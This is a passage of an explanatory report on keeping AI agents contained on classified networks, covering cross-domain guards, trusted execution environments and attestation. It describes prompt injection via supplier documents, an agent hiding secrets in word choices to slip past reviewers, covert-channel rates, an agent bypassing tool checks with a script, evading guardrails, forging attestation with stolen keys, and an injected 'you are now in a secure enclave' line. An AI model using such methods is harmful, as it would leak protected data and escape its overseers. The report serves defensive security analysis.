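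Besides losing reliability, an agent behind a one-way link cannot look anything up on the other side, because a search has to send a query out and get an answer back. The agent can search only what somebody has already copied in.

Agencies that need traffic both ways often install two diodes, one up to the classified network and one down to the open network, each with its own filters. Each fibre carries data in only one direction, but together they form a loop. The hardware guarantees that data cannot bypass the filters for its direction. Whether secrets stay in depends on the filters on the way down, which consist of software and people.

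### A report going down

The agent finds that the supplier is late and drafts an unclassified message asking for a new date. The Bell–LaPadula rules forbid the agent to send it because the agent has read secret files. The guard is allowed to send it because it is a trusted subject, which is exempt from that restriction, and its checks have to justify the exemption.

The guard first compares the classification field in a fixed-format message with what the destination network may hold, and blocks a message marked secret from going to an open network. It also searches for forbidden words, such as code names, and removes comments, tracked changes and other hidden material. An unusual volume of traffic or a transfer at an unusual hour raises an alarm. If the software cannot judge a message, someone who knows the subject must read it and approve its release.

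NIST advises organisations to ask whether a label is correct, whether anyone could have altered it, and how firmly it is attached to the data. A digital signature can reveal changes to the label and bind it to the data. Checking that the label is correct is much harder, because someone has to understand the data and know what is secret about it.

That job falls to the human reviewer. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as messages become longer or more frequent. Agents are likely to make messages both longer and more frequent. A reviewer who used to approve five messages a day from colleagues could face several hundred from agents, all fluent and almost all harmless.

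### Letting AI choose the labels

The Pentagon now plans to use AI in producing the classification labels themselves. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memorandum, issued by Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg on 5 October, that gives the department six months to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools developed by the Air Force. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which determine what information is secret. Until now, specially designated officials have made these decisions.

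The department has good reasons to want help. Several hundred officials hold this authority, and an Air Force notice in August described outdated documents, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Over-classification also weakens security, because people who cannot get a harmless document through the guard have a reason to look for a way around it.

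Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and that most information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also worried that the system might make mistakes faster than people do, and that nobody would catch them. A person who mislabels a report affects only that report, but an error in the department's single reference could affect every document that staff mark using it. The guards would let those documents through because each label would match its destination.

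Wallin also raised the problem of aggregation, where an adversary can sometimes work out a secret from several facts that are harmless separately. A guard that checks one message at a time will miss this. The supplier might learn nothing from a single request for rotor blades, but forty requests with delivery dates and places could reveal where a squadron is going. It is not yet public which models ACME will use, or whether ACME will decide classifications or only propose them for an official to sign.

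### Who approves a guard

In the United States, the NSA sets the requirements for these devices and oversees their testing. According to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, that office also gathers intelligence on threats to them. A January 2022 White House memorandum required agencies to report their progress towards Raise the Bar and any funding shortfalls that hindered it.

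Adam described how a device gets approved. An agency that needs a link between classified and open networks should first check the NSA's list of approved devices, called the baseline, because only devices on it may connect to the department's classified networks. Building a new device takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. A laboratory tests all its functions, including those the customer does not plan to use, and later tests any changes. After installation, testers examine the device again on site, and officials weigh the remaining risk before allowing the connection. Patching, inspections and a yearly renewal follow. Top-secret networks may use a different process.

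This procedure is demanding by the standards of commercial software, although outsiders cannot judge how hard the tests are while the requirements stay restricted. The Australian Signals Directorate stresses that accepting the risk of one device in one setting does not carry over to another, and that a new use can weaken the original. A guard approved for messages written by staff would therefore need a new assessment before carrying an agent's messages, even in an identical format.

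Guards contain software, which can have flaws, and Adam listed them as high-value targets. An agent that can run code on the high side could probe the guard from there, and yearly updates seem slow given that Mythos reportedly found flaws in classified systems within hours. New guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responds partly to AI that discovers weaknesses, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, and is phasing out the older British designs for importing and exporting data. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance can eliminate the risk and asks organisations to examine the whole path their data takes.

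### What gets past the filters when an agent is reading

Suppose the supplier's schedule includes a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to include the squadron's destination in its reply. The sentence contains no malware or forbidden characters. The parser finds ordinary text, both filters pass it, and the guard copies it unchanged into the new document. Rebuilding a file changes its bytes but keeps its meaning, so it doesn't remove a prompt injection, which works through what the text means.

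NIST's catalogue of controls distinguishes structured data from free text. Every field in structured data has a known purpose, so a filter can require a date in one place and a number in another. Free text has no structure from which engineers can write rules about its sensitivity. The same distinction determines how exposed an agent is to instructions in incoming data. There is almost no room for an instruction in the supplier's schedule if it arrives as part numbers, quantities and dates, but the guard can do little about one if the schedule arrives as a letter.

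An agency could add a language model to the filters to look for injected instructions. The model would stop some of them, but it would have to read the same hostile text and might follow the instructions itself.

When data moves from a classified network to an open one, an agent can hide information in fluent prose. The Australian Signals Directorate considers the ways of hiding data inside valid data effectively unlimited, and concludes that a guard handling complicated formats can only reduce the rate of leakage. Searching for forbidden words will not stop someone who is trying to get data out.

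Together, the two weaknesses allow a complete attack. The supplier's letter carries an instruction up to the classified network. The agent follows it and hides the destination in the wording of its next enquiry, which a reviewer approves because nothing looks wrong, and the message goes down to the supplier. Each diode works as designed throughout. The Directorate's list of threats already includes malicious software that travels up to send secrets down. An agent following injected instructions does the same thing without the attacker having to get any software across.

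The most widely deployed cross-domain devices, which Adam calls access solutions, let someone at a high-side computer operate a desktop on a lower network. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down, and a picture of the screen comes back. The main protection against a leak is that a cleared person is typing. If an agency let an AI agent search the open web through such a desktop, every search would export data with no label and no release officer to review it. A single search could carry a 256-bit encryption key, which is 64 characters long in hexadecimal.

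### How long a leak takes

If guards can only slow leaks down, it matters how slow is slow enough. The Pentagon proposed an answer in the 1980s in its standard for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book. One of its chapters, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, set three thresholds:

- Above 100 bits per second, a covert channel counts as high. Many terminals of the time ran at about that rate, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it leaked as fast as it printed.
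- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings, because removing it could cost a great deal.
- Above 1 bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to record use of the channel wherever possible.

The time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by the rate of the channel:

t = S / C, with S in bits and C in bits per second

| Secret | Size in bits | At 0.1 bit/s | At 1 bit/s | At 100 bits/s |
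|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 1 | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | 43 minutes | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | 24,000 | 2.8 days | 6.7 hours | 4 minutes |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 × 10¹² | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

Even a covert channel whose bandwidth the Orange Book called high would take about 2,500 years to leak a terabyte of weights, but a channel at the acceptable limit would leak a key in a few minutes. Rate limits therefore protect bulk data but do very little for keys, which are best kept in hardware that can use them without showing them to the agent. Rate limits do even less to stop the leak of a single damaging fact, which is what Schroeder de Witt expects a capable sender to choose.

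An agent can leak data through its choice of words at rates far below these thresholds. Suppose it writes 500-word reports, each with fifty places where two wordings are equally natural, such as "began" and "started". Each choice can carry one bit, so a report carries 50 hidden bits and six reports carry a 256-bit key. At ten reports a day, the channel averages about one bit every three minutes, much slower than the rate at which the Orange Book recommended keeping records, yet the whole key leaks within a day. The receiver would have to see the reports and know the code. A reviewer could destroy the hidden message by rewriting each report in fresh words, but that would take about as much work as writing the report.

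Fixed formats limit leaks much better than filters for prose. An order form with 1,000 possible part numbers, quantities from 1 to 100 and four levels of priority allows 400,000 different messages, so each form can carry at most log₂ 400,000, or about 18.6 bits. Leaking the key would take at least fourteen forms, which a limit of ten a day would spread over two days. The agent could also signal through the time at which it sends each form, unless the guard releases forms at fixed times. The limit on each form's contents holds even if the agent is wholly hostile, a guarantee no one can give for a prose filter. Fixed formats also make the agent less useful, since much of its value lies in writing to people.

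The American rules no longer set a maximum rate for covert channels. NIST's control on these channels, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, calls for organisations to look for them and estimate their maximum rate. An optional addition, listed in Tenable's *Maximum Bandwidth*, calls for organisations to reduce that rate to a value they choose. Neither measure is in NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, the sets of controls from which agencies normally start, though cross-domain devices have their own additional set of controls.

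### Leaks that need no link

A computer with no network connection still gives off heat, light, sound and radio waves, and researchers have found ways to send data through each of them. *DiskFiltration* (2016) groups these methods as electromagnetic, optical, thermal and acoustic. Early acoustic methods needed loudspeakers, but removing the speakers is not enough, because later methods use the noise of hard drives, cooling fans (*Fansmitter*, 2016) or the power supply (*POWER-SUPPLaY*, 2020). Metal shielding does not stop every leak either, since the method in *ODINI* (2018) uses magnetic fields to get data out of a shielded enclosure.

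These methods work over short distances. *VisiSploit* (2016) lists ranges of about 15 metres for sound and 1 to 8 metres for its own optical method. One ultrasonic experiment with smartphones reached 30 metres. The electromagnetic method in *COVID-bit* (2022) works at about two metres.

These experiments assume that the attacker has already put malicious software on the isolated machine and has a receiver close by. *POWER-SUPPLaY* treats getting in as already shown to be feasible and focuses on getting data out, which it describes as the greater challenge.

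An agent that can run code weakens the assumption that an attacker must first get malware across the gap, because the agent is already inside and an injected instruction could make it transmit data. Getting a receiver within range is still a serious obstacle. In a guarded data centre, a range of two metres or even thirty usually ends well inside the fence, so the attacker would need a bribed employee or a tampered device in the room. An agent in a virtual machine may also have little control over the fans and disks of the computer it runs on. For most agencies, the approved link is the greater danger because it already carries the agent's output to people outside.

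## Running models and agents inside attested, encrypted hardware

A guard at the edge of a network checks what leaves, but it doesn't protect against the people who run the computers inside. While a model is running, its weights and the text it is reading are normally unencrypted in memory. An administrator with enough privileges, or an intruder who has stolen the administrator's account, can copy them. In the helicopter-parts example, either could take the order list, the officer's credentials and the model.

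A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that runs code in encrypted, isolated memory that the machine's operator cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for running language models this way. The design assumes three parties who do not trust each other. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, the customer wants to keep prompts and answers secret, and the service provider wants to show that it can see neither. The design treats everything outside the TEE as already under an attacker's control, including the host's operating system, the network and the storage. On a classified network, the three parties would be an AI developer, an agency and the cloud company that runs the data centre.

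### How the hardware keeps the operator out

On servers, a TEE usually covers a whole virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each protected virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key. An engine on the processor chip encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor, the host software that creates and schedules virtual machines, never has the key, so if it copies the machine's memory, it gets only encrypted data.

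Encryption would be of little use if the operator could start the machine with doctored software. Measured boot addresses this by computing a hash of the code at each stage of start-up, before that code runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the code changes. Measured boot doesn't block doctored software, but it records the hashes so that someone other than the operator can check them.

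Large models run mostly on accelerators, and Nvidia has built similar protection into its graphics processors (GPUs) since the H100. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out much of the design by intercepting traffic between the driver and the chip. As the GPU starts, each of its small security processors checks Nvidia's signature on the next one's software. The GPU and the protected virtual machine then agree on a set of keys. The operator can tap the connection between them, so the virtual machine encrypts each batch of data and leaves it in ordinary shared memory, where the GPU collects it to decrypt internally. A counter makes any replayed batch fail its check.

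Data inside the GPU is unencrypted, because the chip has to compute on it. A firewall blocks the host from that memory and from most of the chip's controls. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every address in the H100's control space, about four million of them. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94% in normal mode to 0.02% in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and no public document explains what they are for.

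They also found that the traffic to the GPU leaked information. The driver encrypted the content of its commands but not most of their metadata, so a hostile operator could see when commands ran and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some. The operator could also infer the size of larger transfers from how long they took. These leaks don't expose prompts, but they give an agent inside the TEE a possible covert channel to a dishonest operator, since the agent can influence how much data moves and when.

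The study did not cover attackers who open up the chip. In 2025, other researchers defeated the processors' protection with cheaper equipment attached to the memory bus.

### Native support or a bridge

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two ways of bringing an accelerator into the protected area. One is native support, in which the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In the purest form, only the accelerator can decrypt anything, and the host's software passes along encrypted data. Nvidia's GPUs, however, need a TEE on the main processor to decrypt the data and encrypt it again for the GPU. The virtual machine running in that TEE is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker who breaks into it gets the GPU's contents as well.

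Accelerators without such features can instead be bridged to a TEE on the main processor. Designers can use hardware rules to let only the processor cores assigned to the TEE reach the accelerator. Or they can treat an entire virtual machine as the TEE and attach the accelerator to it, which is simpler but requires trusting a whole operating system as well. In both cases data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach "is not airtight".

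A bridge can still keep out an attacker who controls only the host's software, but it is weaker against anyone who can tap the connection. In a locked data centre, that person is most likely to be one of the technicians the design was supposed to exclude. Native support is better where the hardware offers it.

### One attestation, step by step

Before handing anything over, a model's owner needs evidence of what the distant machine is running. Attestation provides it, as a signed statement from the hardware about the code it has loaded. In the confidential inference design the weights arrive encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes the check. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar procedure. Put together, they work roughly like this:

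1. As the protected virtual machine starts, the hardware records hashes of its software. The GPU does the same for its own firmware and settings.
2. The program inside asks the key service for the key. The service answers with a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that nobody can reply with an old report from a time when the machine was healthy.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that contains the hashes, the nonce and the public key. The GPU signs a report of its own, using a key derived partly from a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip during manufacture.
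4. A verifier follows each signature back to the manufacturer's root certificate and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate along the way. It compares the hashes with a list of known good values. It also checks that the nonce is the one sent, a result that NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separately.
5. The verifier applies the owner's policy, which might refuse old firmware or a machine in debugging mode.
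6. If everything passes, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the report. Only the program that holds the matching private key can open it, and it then decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The public key in the report ties the proof to one program. Without it, an attacker could forward a genuine report from a healthy machine and collect the key released in response on a different machine. Engineers sometimes fail to make this link securely. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, an industry group's submission on agent security, acknowledges known replay, relay and diversion attacks on protocols that combine attestation with encrypted connections.

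The officer's computer can run the same check before it sends a prompt and encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. If the encryption ends where traffic enters the cloud company's network, the company can read every prompt, and the TEE protects only the model.

An attestation shows that genuine hardware loaded software with a certain hash, but someone still has to know what that software does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code and want the build to be reproducible, so that each party can compile the code separately and get an identical file. They keep the program generic to make this easier. It loads and runs whatever model it receives, contains no secrets of its own, and should rarely need to change.

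If engineers retire a program because of a security flaw but forget to remove its hash from the key service's policy, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation without forging anything, and use the flaw to access the model's weights.

### Who holds the key

The protection of the weights is only as good as the protection of the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for it:

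- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient. But anyone who takes over the right administrator's account can edit the policy and give themselves the key, without ever attacking the TEE.
- A service on the model owner's machines removes that risk. The owner must then build it securely, and the TEE must reach it over an outside network.
- A service inside the TEE needs no outside connection, and the key never leaves protected memory. It is hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage in which to keep a key.

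They read guidelines from RAND, the research organisation, as effectively requiring the key service to run inside the TEE for models whose theft would be most dangerous. For particularly risky models, they also suggest keeping the service switched off until someone needs to load the weights.

Who runs the key service matters in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether a supplier could disable a model. A developer that ran the service could refuse the key the next time the model restarted, though a copy already running would keep working. Encrypting the weights would protect the developer from theft by the host, but if the developer held the key, it would also have the kind of remote control that Michael feared. An agency that wanted to rule this out would have to run the key service itself or accept one sealed inside the TEE.

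### Attestation across an air gap

Checking an attestation report normally requires the internet, because the verifier gets current reference values and certificate status from the manufacturer. Running the verifier on site does not by itself remove this requirement. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that compares the report with the reference values locally but still relies on Nvidia's cloud for those values and the certificate status. Intel's local option for checking Nvidia GPUs has the same dependency.

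An isolated site has to import this material in advance. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* gives a procedure for AMD processors. The isolated machine produces a file identifying the certificates it needs, and staff download them from AMD on a connected computer and carry them back. Staff also load AMD's list of revoked certificates into a local store, which the verifier checks at every attestation. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps reference values and certificate data for NVIDIA GPUs on the customer's premises. Red Hat supports running the attestation and key service on a disconnected network, in a separate cluster from the machines it checks.

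Stored data goes out of date, however. A site that imports revocation lists once a month could keep trusting a compromised chip for weeks after the manufacturer revoked it. These lists are small, signed files in a fixed format, the kind of data that guards handle best, so sites have little reason to import them so rarely.

### What the encryption costs

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured two fairly small models on one rented GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used up to eight of the newer B200 GPUs and changed only the confidential computing setting between runs.

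| Measured by | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, steady flow of requests | First word arrives 21.8–27.8% later; normal mode produces 17.7–21.1% more text |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% less text |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Usually about 1% or less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, tuned | About 1.5% or 3% less text |
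| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Most of the difference probably comes from software. The main processor directs the GPU by handing it many small pieces of work, and in confidential mode each hand-off takes about 12 microseconds longer:

extra time per step = number of hand-offs × 12 microseconds

In one test with standard software, each step of text generation needed about 185 hand-offs, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step of 4.5 milliseconds. Calculation on the GPU barely slowed. Bundling the hand-offs into one removes most of the delay, and a further patch lets the GPU keep working while finished text travels back. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also slows the system, which software can reduce but not eliminate.

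Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead figures, but they also publish unfavourable results and explain what causes each overhead. An agency that installs standard software without tuning it should expect figures closer to those of Wang and colleagues, who suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on similar machines.

Encrypted hardware may slow agents more than it slows models that write long answers. In a test on eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance penalty of about 14% for answers of 256 tokens (fragments of words) and a few percent for answers of 2,048. An agent that reads a page and replies with a one-line request to a tool is closer to the shorter case. Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up and attestation time, which would matter if an agency started a new virtual machine for every task.

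### Agents in separate compartments

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers a model that takes in text and returns text. An agent also has a runtime, tools, memory and credentials, which may come from different companies. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's runtime, the model and outside applications into separate TEEs on a single device, such as a phone.

The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which calls its protected virtual machines realms. Firmware of about 27,000 lines enforces their isolation, so nobody has to trust the hypervisor, which has about 300,000 lines. Each supplier starts a realm from a public software image, checks the realm's attestation, and only then sends in its secret part, such as the weights or the agent's instructions. The realms check one another before they communicate through shared memory that the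 device's operating system cannot read.

No CCA hardware was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues built AgenTEE on an inexpensive development board with prototype firmware. They tested two agents, a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two very small models, GPT2-Medium and a one-billion-parameter Llama. They reported that the median time from request to answer, over nine queries, was less than 5.15% longer than when the same parts ran as ordinary processes. With the Llama model, for example, the chatbot's time rose from 277.80 to 289.55 seconds.

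That is almost five minutes for one answer, so the percentage is hard to apply to a machine fast enough for practical use. A fixed delay of a few seconds would be barely noticeable in a five-minute wait but obvious in a five-second one. The experiment also timed only the exchange between agent and model, where Abdollahi and colleagues expected most of the overhead, so it did not measure the delay for an agent that makes many calls to applications in other realms. The experiment shows that the arrangement works but provides little evidence of how fast it would run on future hardware.

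Separate realms have a security advantage over one large TEE because a flawed travel application cannot read the agent's instructions or another application's credentials. In the officer's case, a compromised parcel-tracking tool could not search the agent's memory for the password to the orders database, but it would still receive whatever the agent sent it.

### What a TEE does not stop

The protections described so far shield the code inside the TEE from the machine's operator, but they do not protect anyone else from that code. If the officer's agent obeys an instruction hidden in a supplier's e-mail, the hardware detects nothing wrong, because the agent's software has not changed since start-up.

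*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, says that a TEE will "faithfully execute" an agent's flawed behaviour. If someone tampered with a model's weights during training, attestation will still confirm that the machine loaded the intended files, and the TEE will run the poisoned model. The Pentagon's worry about a sabotaged update would therefore remain even if every model on its networks ran in a TEE.

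Forough and colleagues sort attackers by what they control, and the value of a TEE varies enormously between them:

| Attacker | What a TEE helps prevent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who plants instructions in a document | Very little | The agent obeys, and leaks data through its own tools |
| Another customer on the same machine | Direct reading of memory | Inference from timing and shared hardware |
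| The machine's operator | Reading or altering the agent's memory | Shutting the agent down; watching traffic |
| A compromised fellow agent | Posing as a different program, if agents attest to each other | Lies from a program that really is what it claims to be |

A TEE can also make an agent harder to supervise. Many security products inspect a program's memory from outside, which the Confidential Computing Consortium notes a TEE prevents. The host also cannot check a protected program's integrity while it runs. On Nvidia's GPUs, the standard tools for tracing the chip's activity turn off in confidential mode because their output could reveal protected data.

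The host can still see the volume, timing and destination of the agent's traffic, though usually not the content. It can also turn the machine off. Descriptions of TEEs list this as a limitation, because a TEE cannot guarantee that a customer's program will keep running. For confinement it is reassuring, because an operator who cannot read an agent's memory can still stop the agent.

Any closer supervision has to be part of the design before the TEE is sealed. The approved program might, for example, send a record of every tool request to a log that the agency controls. Attestation can then help with confinement by proving that the logging code is present and unmodified.

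### Attesting the guardrail

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a platform that runs agents in protected virtual machines and enforces a written policy on what they may do. The policy restrains an agent that follows an injected instruction. The TEE stops the cloud's operator from secretly changing the policy, and attestation lets outsiders check it.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler system to test how far such a proof can be trusted. In its scenario, a customer uses somebody else's agent online. The developer promises that a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs, actions and answers, is running. The customer can't check this, and the developer doesn't want to reveal how the agent works.

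The proposed design puts a public guardrail and a public wrapper program into a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the hardware hashes both. The developer's private agent is loaded afterwards and is not hashed. The wrapper is set up as the agent's only route to a language model, so it can screen everything that passes between them. When the customer asks for proof, the hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the wrapper and guardrail and a hash of the answer. The customer can verify this statement offline in about five milliseconds.

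Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's version of a TEE. They tried to cheat it in three ways:

- They changed a line of the guardrail's code, and the check failed in 10 out of 10 attempts.
- They altered one byte of the signed statement, and the check failed in 100 out of 100.
- They altered the agent's answer after signing, and the check again failed in 100 out of 100.

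These results confirm that the cryptography was implemented correctly, but such crude tampering was unlikely to succeed anyway. The protection slowed the guardrail and the agent's answers by 25–38%. It also required a server that cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the roughly one cent for a typical server running the agent without a TEE.

A customer could have valid proof that a guardrail ran and still receive much of what it was supposed to block. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in the test set. Because it is public, a dishonest developer can also study it and train or instruct the agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise their proof as a proof of safety.

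They also identify a gap in the design. The agent goes into the same TEE as the guardrail after the hardware has taken its measurement. If the agent can run commands there, it may bypass the guardrail or interfere with it while the attestation still shows the original hash. The officer's agent similarly got around checks on its tool requests by running a script. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text, such as instructions, not executable code, but that would rule out many useful agents.

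A more secure design would run the guardrail on a separate machine, as a gateway that is the agent's only connection to the outside. The agent could then run any code without affecting the gateway. A separation kernel, a very small operating-system core that keeps partitions of one machine apart, could serve the same purpose on a single computer. Hempel and colleagues' monitor already runs outside the agent, but it depends on a trustworthy host. Running that monitor in an attested TEE would let the data owner confirm that the approved version was in place before releasing any credentials to the agent. The agent could stay in an ordinary virtual machine, where the operator can inspect it, or run in a second TEE if its data must be hidden from the operator too.

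Such a gateway would still wrongly pass or block some messages. Attestation would show that every message had gone through the approved check, but how well the check worked would depend on its rules.

### Telling an agent that it is in a TEE

Some proposals go further and expect the agent to behave differently because it is in a TEE. In an "NDAI zone", an inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate inside a TEE. Their owners receive the agreement if the agents reach a deal; otherwise, the program deletes the whole conversation. The inventor's agent can therefore describe the invention freely, without the usual risk that the investor will use the idea without a deal. Two allied intelligence services might want to compare information on the same terms.

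The scheme works only if the agents treat the protection as real, but a language model cannot detect what machine it runs on, and its only information about the machine comes from its input. Bottazzi and Park (2026) took up this problem in *Security awareness in LLM agents* after an attempt to use such zones in the board game Diplomacy. Agents with access to secret negotiations formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents without it.

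In the main experiment, ten models played the inventor's agent and answered an investor's question about each of ten inventions. Each model was tested five times on each invention in each of four situations, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each answer from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
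| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

The unsupported claim raised disclosure by almost half. A successful check added very little on average, but individual models changed a lot, in opposite directions. When the check passed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's each fell by about 71%. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after the claim alone.

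Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably notice danger signals but cannot reliably verify safety. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It used a tool that reported whether the attestation check had passed, in place of a real TEE and real attestation. The models had no signature to examine, so one that withheld a trade secret after the tool returned only "true" may have been sensibly cautious. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of belief, since a model can accept that the environment is secure and still prefer to withhold the secret.

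The effect of the unsupported claim is the more worrying result for a government agency. If a sentence in the prompt can make an agent disclose more, an outsider might get the same effect by injecting the sentence "you are now in a secure enclave". A false report of a failed check could make an agent withhold information from a colleague who needs it. It is safer to leave the judgement to ordinary software, such as the key service in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. That service checks the signature and the nonce before it releases anything, so an agent on the wrong machine never receives the secret and cannot be tricked into revealing it.

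## The memory-bus attacks of 2025 on trusted hardware

A key service that gives secrets only to attested machines relies on the keys that sign attestation reports staying secret. In autumn 2025, researchers stole such keys from Intel server processors by attaching a device to the memory bus, the wiring that carries data between a processor and its memory modules. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

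Three attacks on the memory bus, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, became public within about a month. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. The attacker needs physical access to install the interposer and control of the server's operating system or hypervisor. The machine's operator, whom a TEE is supposed to keep out, has both.

### Patterns in encrypted memory

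Someone who taps the bus of a protected server sees only encrypted data. But Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the result depends only on the key, the memory address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext on the bus. Suppose the logistics officer's agent stores an order's priority at a fixed address, as either "urgent" or "routine". An eavesdropper sees one of two ciphertexts for that address and can tell when the priority changes. If he learns the priority once from another source, he can read that field from then on without the encryption key.

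Signing keys can leak in a similar way. A common method of signing looks up values in a small table, and a secret number determines which entries it uses. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues needed to watch only one signature to match the ciphertexts on the bus to the table's entries and work out the secret number, which gave them the signing key.

Mixing a counter that changes with every write into the encryption would hide the repetition. SGX, Intel's older TEE, had stronger memory encryption on personal computers but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption on servers so that it could cover up to a terabyte. The server version also lost protection against replay, in which an attacker puts old encrypted data back into memory and the processor accepts it as current.

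### Three attacks in one autumn

Battering RAM is the work of Jesse De Meulemeester, David Oswald, Ingrid Verbauwhede and Jo Van Bulck, from KU Leuven in Belgium and two British universities. Their interposer behaves normally while the server starts up, so it passes the processor's startup checks. Then, "with just a flip of a switch", it redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, as they wrote on a website quoted by The Hacker News (2025), a security news site.

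WireTap and TEE.fail read traffic on the memory bus without altering it. Overlapping teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap for DDR4 memory and then TEE.fail for the newer DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of a set-up for recording bus traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the signals on an outdated instrument.

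| Attack | Processors | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Free reading and writing of SGX memory; a way to corrupt or replay AMD's protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key for signing attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key; signing keys from inside an AMD protected machine |

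KU Leuven is the source for the price of the Battering RAM board. The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain.

AMD's newest processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a protected machine's encrypted memory. AMD added it because earlier software-only attacks had found patterns in the ciphertext. It did not stop TEE.fail, because the interposer reads the bus directly.

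### What a stolen attestation key allows

Stealing an attestation key compromises more than the server it came from, because the attacker can use it to sign a report claiming that any computer is running any software inside a TEE. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from a machine that Intel's own verification rated fully up to date.

An attacker could use such a key against the officer's agency without going near its servers. He buys a server of the same type, extracts its key, and asks the agency's key service for the key that decrypts the model's weights. With the request he presents a report, signed with the extracted key, that contains the approved hashes and his own public key. The signature leads back to Intel's root certificate and the nonce is fresh, so the service encrypts the decryption key for him. WireTap's developers used a similar attack on Secret Network, a blockchain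 that keeps its users' data confidential. They joined its test network with a forged attestation and received the seed from which the network derives its keys.

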